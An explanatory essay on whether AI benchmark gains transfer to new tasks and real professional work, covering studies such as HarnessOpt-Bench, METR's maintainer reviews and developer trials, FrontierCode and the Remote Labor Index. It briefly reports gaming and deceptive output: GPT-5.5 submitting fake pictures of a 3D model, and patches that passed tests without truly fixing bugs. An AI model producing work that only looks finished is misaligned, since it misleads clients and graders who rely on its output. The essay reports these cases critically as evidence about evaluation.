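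A further weakness of principal component analysis here is that it finds a first component in any table of numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a factor model, unlike principal component analysis, makes assumptions that the data can contradict. Better evidence has to come from cases where the two readings predict different results.

### Tests that nobody trained for

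The essay on Claudiness proposes an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. If scores on it rise along with general capability, that would support the view that a single ability underlies scores on different benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the best-known examples may exaggerate how often gains fail to carry over.

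Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested a skill that few benchmarks had measured, improving another model's harness. The tested model receives a simple starting harness and may rewrite any part of it, including the instructions, tools and memory. This harness works on three of the benchmark's four sets of tasks, but on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for assistants, it is a stub that scores zero. The model can try its changes on practice tasks, with a limit on the number of trials. It then submits one version, which runs on hidden tasks. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

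gain = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of documents, the starting harness scored 34%. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5's harnesses scored about 78% on average, an average gain of 0.67 of the difference between 34% and a perfect score.

Ursekar and colleagues tested whether newer models were better at this, using five Claude Opus releases, from 4.5 to 5, and five OpenAI releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each family on OfficeQA in one coding harness and on GAIA in two, which gave six series over the same eight months. The rank correlation between release order and gain was between 0.90 and 1.00 in each series.

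With five releases, a correlation of 0.90 means that one neighbouring pair is out of order. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so chance would produce one about 4% of the time in a single series. The six series aren't independent, because they share models and tasks, but the trend is clearly real.

The result is good evidence that progress carried over to a new task, though not a very distant one. Improving a harness requires writing and debugging code, which developers heavily train models to do. Newer models may also have known more about GAIA, which is public. The researchers didn't limit how many tokens the models could use while working on the harness, but runs of the same model that used more tokens did not achieve larger gains.

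The results on TASTE are much less encouraging. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model's choices matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

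This doesn't show that models have become worse at judging research. With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is about 5 points, so a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The 60% in August was at the edge of that range and was the best of several results, so it was probably partly luck.

However, the test is large enough to rule out a big improvement. A model that agreed with the experts as often as other humans do would score about 77%, more than five standard errors above chance. So the newer models seem to have gained little or nothing here, though they are much better than their predecessors at many other things. The labels are opinions, so a model could disagree with the experts and still have good judgment, but it would be a poor substitute for those experts.

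Learning from experience may be another exception. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts, and reported that models struggled to do so. If later models do well on it, the timing will matter, because developers can train for a test once it is well known, and a rising score is then no longer evidence of transfer. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 call for the same caution, since the best-known unusual tests are also attractive targets for such training.

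### Training on one task and testing on others

In a controlled training experiment, researchers know what changed between the old model and the new one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares each of seven public models, which other groups had tuned to do better on SWE-bench, with the model it was based on.

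They built three tests of 359 items each from Django, which supplies 46% of the items in SWE-bench Verified. In method generation, the model writes a missing piece of a program from its description. In completion, it gets the first half of the piece and writes the rest. In repair, it gets a file with one damaged piece, along with the error report, and has to find and fix the damage. If the tuning had taught general programming, or even just knowledge of Django, these tests should have been among the easiest places to see it. They also added 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, which don't involve an existing project.

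The table shows each tuned model's change in percentage points from its base model.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
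| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench. On the other tests, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10, and no gain was larger than 4.7 points. Many of these changes could be due to chance, since the standard error on the Django tests is about 2.5 points by Wang's rule of thumb. Even so, gains of around 30 points on SWE-bench did not bring similar gains on the other tests.

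Some of the large losses came from failures to follow instructions. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes didn't use the required format, so their scores may understate the ability they retained. But most of the other models used the format and still didn't improve.

Shibaev and colleagues also tuned two Qwen models on one Django task at a time. Scores on the tuned task always improved, by 5 to 23 points. Scores on the other tasks fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. For example, tuning the larger model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8.

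This is strong evidence that narrow tuning of small models produces narrow gains, but weaker evidence about SWE-bench itself. The tuned models had practised as agents, searching through a project with tools over many steps, whereas the three Django tests give the model one attempt without tools. The tuning may have taught them to search and test code well, which would help with many tasks but not with the Django tests.

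The study's findings also can't be applied directly to a major release, because its models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and received extra training for one purpose. Leading developers train larger models on many kinds of task together, partly to prevent losses like those in the table. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a foundation model's improvement on many different benchmarks is stronger evidence of a general gain.

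The training method may also matter. DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven models with more gains than declines, and its makers used reinforcement learning rather than imitation of recorded attempts. This is weak evidence, since it is only one model and its base differs from that of the other six, but *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* also found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised scores on four newer benchmarks. Neither result shows whether such training helps with tasks far from code, such as legal analysis. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the coding tasks and one without, and test both on legal tasks.

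The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings better than either one alone. Training on one narrow task can fail to improve performance on closely related tasks, which would be surprising if a single ability determined performance on every task. But successive releases improved steadily at optimising harnesses, a task that probably few developers had trained for directly. Gains seem to carry over fairly well to tasks that use the same skills as the developer's training, and much less reliably to other tasks.

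### Choosing a transfer test in advance

A transfer test is informative only if the tester chooses it before seeing the result and would accept a failure, because one can easily find a task on which a new model improved and nearly as easily find one on which it didn't. The choice of test should follow from the claim. If a developer says a model is better at "reasoning", a suitable test might be finding contradictions in witness statements, which requires reasoning but is very different from a coding or mathematics benchmark.

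The tester also needs to know how large a gain to expect. One way is to run several older models on the new test and fit the same curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. Say this gives a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. If the old model has an index of 155 and the new one 165, the curve predicts scores of 62% and 82%. The tester can write down this 20-point gain before running the new model. If the new model then scores 66% on 100 items, it is 16 points short of the prediction, or more than three standard errors. The general gain has mostly failed to carry over, unless the curve itself is badly wrong. (With only a few older models, it might be.)

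The test should have enough items to distinguish the expected gain from no gain. By Wang's rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain requires about 200 items with one run each, while a 24-point gain requires about 35. The old model should score near the middle of the range, because a test that it almost always passes or fails leaves too little room for the two predictions to differ.

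It helps to include one task close to the developer's benchmarks and one or two distant ones. If the new model fails even the close task, the tester should check for a problem with the format or the harness before concluding that nothing carried over. The tester should publish every result, including inconvenient ones.

Zhu's study shows how much it can matter to choose the method of analysis in advance. Zhu predicted that removing the effect of release date would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 points. It fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop would have been 24.1 points, so a researcher who chose the method after seeing the results could have reported a success.

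The plan also didn't specify which prediction method to use for testing whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one average. Several factors did better than the average with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu reported both results, but a stricter plan would have named the method beforehand. Someone testing a new model should likewise choose the prompt, the effort setting and the scoring rule before the first run, since changing any of them afterwards could turn a failure into a success.

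## Do benchmark gains show up in real work?

Most buyers want to know whether a benchmark gain will carry over to their own work. That work differs from a benchmark in how clearly tasks are defined, as well as in subject. Whoever writes a benchmark item has to make it clear enough to grade, so they decide in advance what counts as finished. At work, making that decision can be a large part of the job. For example, when a customer complains that an export "is slow", the programmer has to find out which export, how slow it is, and whether anyone would mind a fix that uses more memory.

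The fix then has to fit into a large existing system whose conventions are not fully documented, and a reviewer has to approve it. The issues and pull requests behind SWE-bench often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, according to OpenAI, but a model taking the test can't ask anyone what they meant.

### What software maintainers accept

METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers came from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

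Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model that produces mergeable patches for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals don't include, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

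METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues checked, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that overly strict tests are fairly common.

For comparing releases, the trends in the automatic scores and the maintainers' scores matter more than the gap between them. The automatic scores seem to have risen faster, but how much faster depends heavily on the analysis.

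| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Extra rise in the automatic score, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, all five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted, all five models | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led at their release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |

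The gap appears in every row, but the trend doesn't, and METR treats the slower improvement as weak evidence.

The reasons for rejection give more detail about individual upgrades. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches became mergeable, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches barely rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, for instance because they ignored the project's standards. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, code quality improved, but the number of reviewed patches that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, so the benchmark alone would not have shown most of the gain.

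The newest of these models came out in September 2025, so the merge rates are out of date. Each model also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, which a human contributor normally has. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what models can do.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tries to automate the maintainer's decision about whether to merge code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They decided which requirements would block a merge and which would only affect quality. They then tested their grading, first by trying to get a lazy or wrong solution accepted and then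 by trying to get an unusual but valid one rejected.

The grading covers much more than whether the program works:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes on broken code checks nothing.
- The patch must stay within limits on its size and on which files it touches.
- If the agent has chosen different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the hidden tests to fit, which avoids the fault in SWE-bench's Pylint item.
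- A judge model checks the style of the code against written criteria.

In one FrontierCode task, the agent must replace every printed warning in a program with a call to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same today, but if someone later redirects the warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocking fault, so the whole patch scores zero. A human reviewer would probably have left a short comment and merged the corrected version soon afterwards. FrontierCode therefore measures how often a model's work needs no correction, which is a stricter standard than whether the work is useful.

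In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks from more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its grading puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a task describes a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in points |
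|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 32.4% | 18.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition advertised in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that its own model, SWE-2, came within a point of Fable 5.1 on version 1.1. On version 2.0 it is 8.5 points behind, so it no longer appears to have caught up with the leading models. But Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gain from that training seems to have held on harder tasks, although both leads are small enough that chance could have affected them.

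Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 in November, 16.7 points above Fable 5.1. By Wang's rule of thumb, that is nearly four standard errors for a benchmark of 132 tasks. The tasks are private and the grading is strict, so this is better evidence of a gain in practical programming than most figures in the release table. Fable 5.2's lead of 3.6 points over Opus 5.5 is within the margin of error.

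Cost per task complicates the choice between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at high effort. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same at maximum effort but cost $12.82, although its tokens are half the price. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 and did worse than at the next setting down.

A disadvantage of private tasks is that outsiders can't check the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in the results, but the benchmark shows little sign of favouritism, since Cognition's own model came near the bottom of the company's table.

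### Do developers finish sooner?

A mergeable patch may still save no time if the developer spends an hour explaining the task and another checking the result. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, even though the best models of the time could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

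That result is out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten returning developers took 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it in the first trial, and about 82 for the returning developers in the second. If the two estimates are independent, the change is a little over two standard errors. The improvement is probably real, but better models are only one possible cause. The tools around the models had also changed, the developers had more practice, and the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

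METR considers the new figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

A randomised trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time needed by 75% on 40 of them and by nothing on the other 60. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, only 10 of the 70 tasks left in the trial benefit, and the average saving falls to about 11%. The randomisation is still fair, but it applies only to the tasks the developer submitted.

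Some participants also didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI. If those tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to account for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a high speedup, and arrives at about 20%. This suggests that the average benefit of late-2025 tools was moderate even under these assumptions, though the author doesn't offer the figure as a best guess. Some developers report far larger benefits, but METR's first trial showed that such self-reports can be badly wrong. For the same reason, METR (2026) treats its later survey on speed and value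 as a flawed complement to other evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a whole organisation. It draws partly on internal data and staff interviews, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks.

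If this is right, better models are speeding up real research. But METR measured the output of that research largely through performance on tasks with clear answers, so the assessment isn't independent evidence that benchmark gains carry over to messier work.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations. The model produces work such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and experienced professionals compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The share of comparisons that the model won or tied nearly doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but OpenAI did not include the benchmark in its table for GPT-6 Astra.

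The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of complete freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects that took people more than 6,000 hours in total, across 23 fields including architecture, video animation and game development. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the results, gives a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human graders compare an AI agent's work with the paid freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

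The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores for several releases. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects, assuming each model attempted all 240.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

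GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of these freelance projects to a client's standard. The projects are longer, and many require design software or several kinds of file. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks in both too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Even the freelance projects come with a written brief and all the input files.

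The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects a stronger harness as well as better models. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used a harness in which, according to 新智元, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The earlier models had a weaker harness. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, because of its higher token prices, and $50 for the other two. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which had the same harness and budget, but their difference of five projects could easily be chance. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, without accounting for both models attempting the same projects, though some of the lead may come from the larger budget.

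The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. At that point, the evaluators had run only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an AI grader calibrated on older models. When applied to newer models, the AI grader got the ranking roughly right but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. If the grader was accurate for GPT-5.2, it would have shown scores rising from 2.5% for that model to nearly 19% for GPT-5.5, instead of to 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file. As models get better at producing work that looks finished, automatic grading may exaggerate their progress.

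Success also depends on the type of work. In the original results, Scale Labs found that successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The published scores stop at July 2026, so they don't cover Fable 5.2 or either version of GPT-6 Astra.

### Two very large rewrites

Some of the most impressive evidence from 2026 comes from single projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes converting about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that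 the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

These are real products, and a single success shows that such a project is possible. But like the mathematics results that OpenAI selected, these examples don't show how often such projects succeed, because teams that gave up on a rewrite are less likely to report it. The estimate of a year or two is also one engineer's judgment about a project that nobody carried out.

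Rewrites suit AI agents unusually well. The old program shows in detail what the new one should do, which removes most of the uncertainty about aims that makes other work hard. Engineers can also run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Bun's new code was produced at nearly 49,000 lines a day, too fast for anyone to have read it all closely, so confidence in it must come mainly from testing. A team designing a new product for a client who hasn't decided what they want can't rely on comparison with an old program.

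Anthropic makes a similar claim for Fable 5.2, saying that before its release the model helped Anthropic's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". The announcement also quotes enthusiastic customers. Franzen notes that Anthropic selected these testimonials, but takes from them two things any team could measure: how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

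### How to test an upgrade on your own work

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by testing the old and new models on its own past work. Epoch AI did something close to this in 2026 with regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded to the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, although scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the index.

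The choice of tasks matters most. The tester should pick them by a fixed rule, such as every fifth task the team completed last quarter, because people choosing by hand tend to remember the interesting ones. Routine work should make up the same share of the sample as it does of an ordinary week. Each model should get the original request, including any vague wording, and the files as they were when the request arrived, without the later history that contains the solution.

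Both models need the same harness, permissions and spending limit, and the effort setting the organisation would use. If the new model comes with a new harness, testing both models with both harnesses shows how much each change contributes.

The people who would normally approve the work should grade it, without knowing which model produced it. Someone else should remove names and other giveaways and shuffle the order. It helps to mix in the work the team originally accepted, as METR did, because the share graders now reject shows how strict or inconsistent they are. It is enough for graders to mark each piece as accepted, accepted after small changes, or rejected. They should also record how long each review took. A judge model can do a first pass, but people should check its verdicts on the new model as well as the old one, given the failure on the Remote Labor Index.

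Suppose a company runs 60 past tasks and counts the first two grades as accepted:

| | New model accepted | New model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old model accepted | 24 | 5 |
| Old model rejected | 14 | 17 |

The old model succeeds on 29 tasks and the new one on 38, a gain of 15 points. Only the 19 tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails help show whether the gain is real. The new model succeeds on 14 of these and the old model on 5. If the upgrade made no difference, each of the 19 would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The upgrade probably helps, but the company would need about 100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size at the usual significance threshold.

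The company should look closely at the five tasks that got worse, even though more tasks improved. Running both models on those five several more times will show which failures were bad luck. If most of the remaining failures involve, say, changes to the customer database, the company can keep the old model for that work and use the new one elsewhere. It should also consider how much harm each failure would do, since wrongly refunding every customer once could cost more than the 14 improvements save.

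Past tasks can't show how a model responds to questions and corrections from colleagues. To test that, the company can assign incoming tasks at random to the old or the new model for a few weeks, then compare the time to approval, how often someone had to step in, the cost, and how many changes the team later had to undo. Nobody has to work without AI, so staff have much less reason to withhold tasks from the comparison than the developers in METR's trial did.
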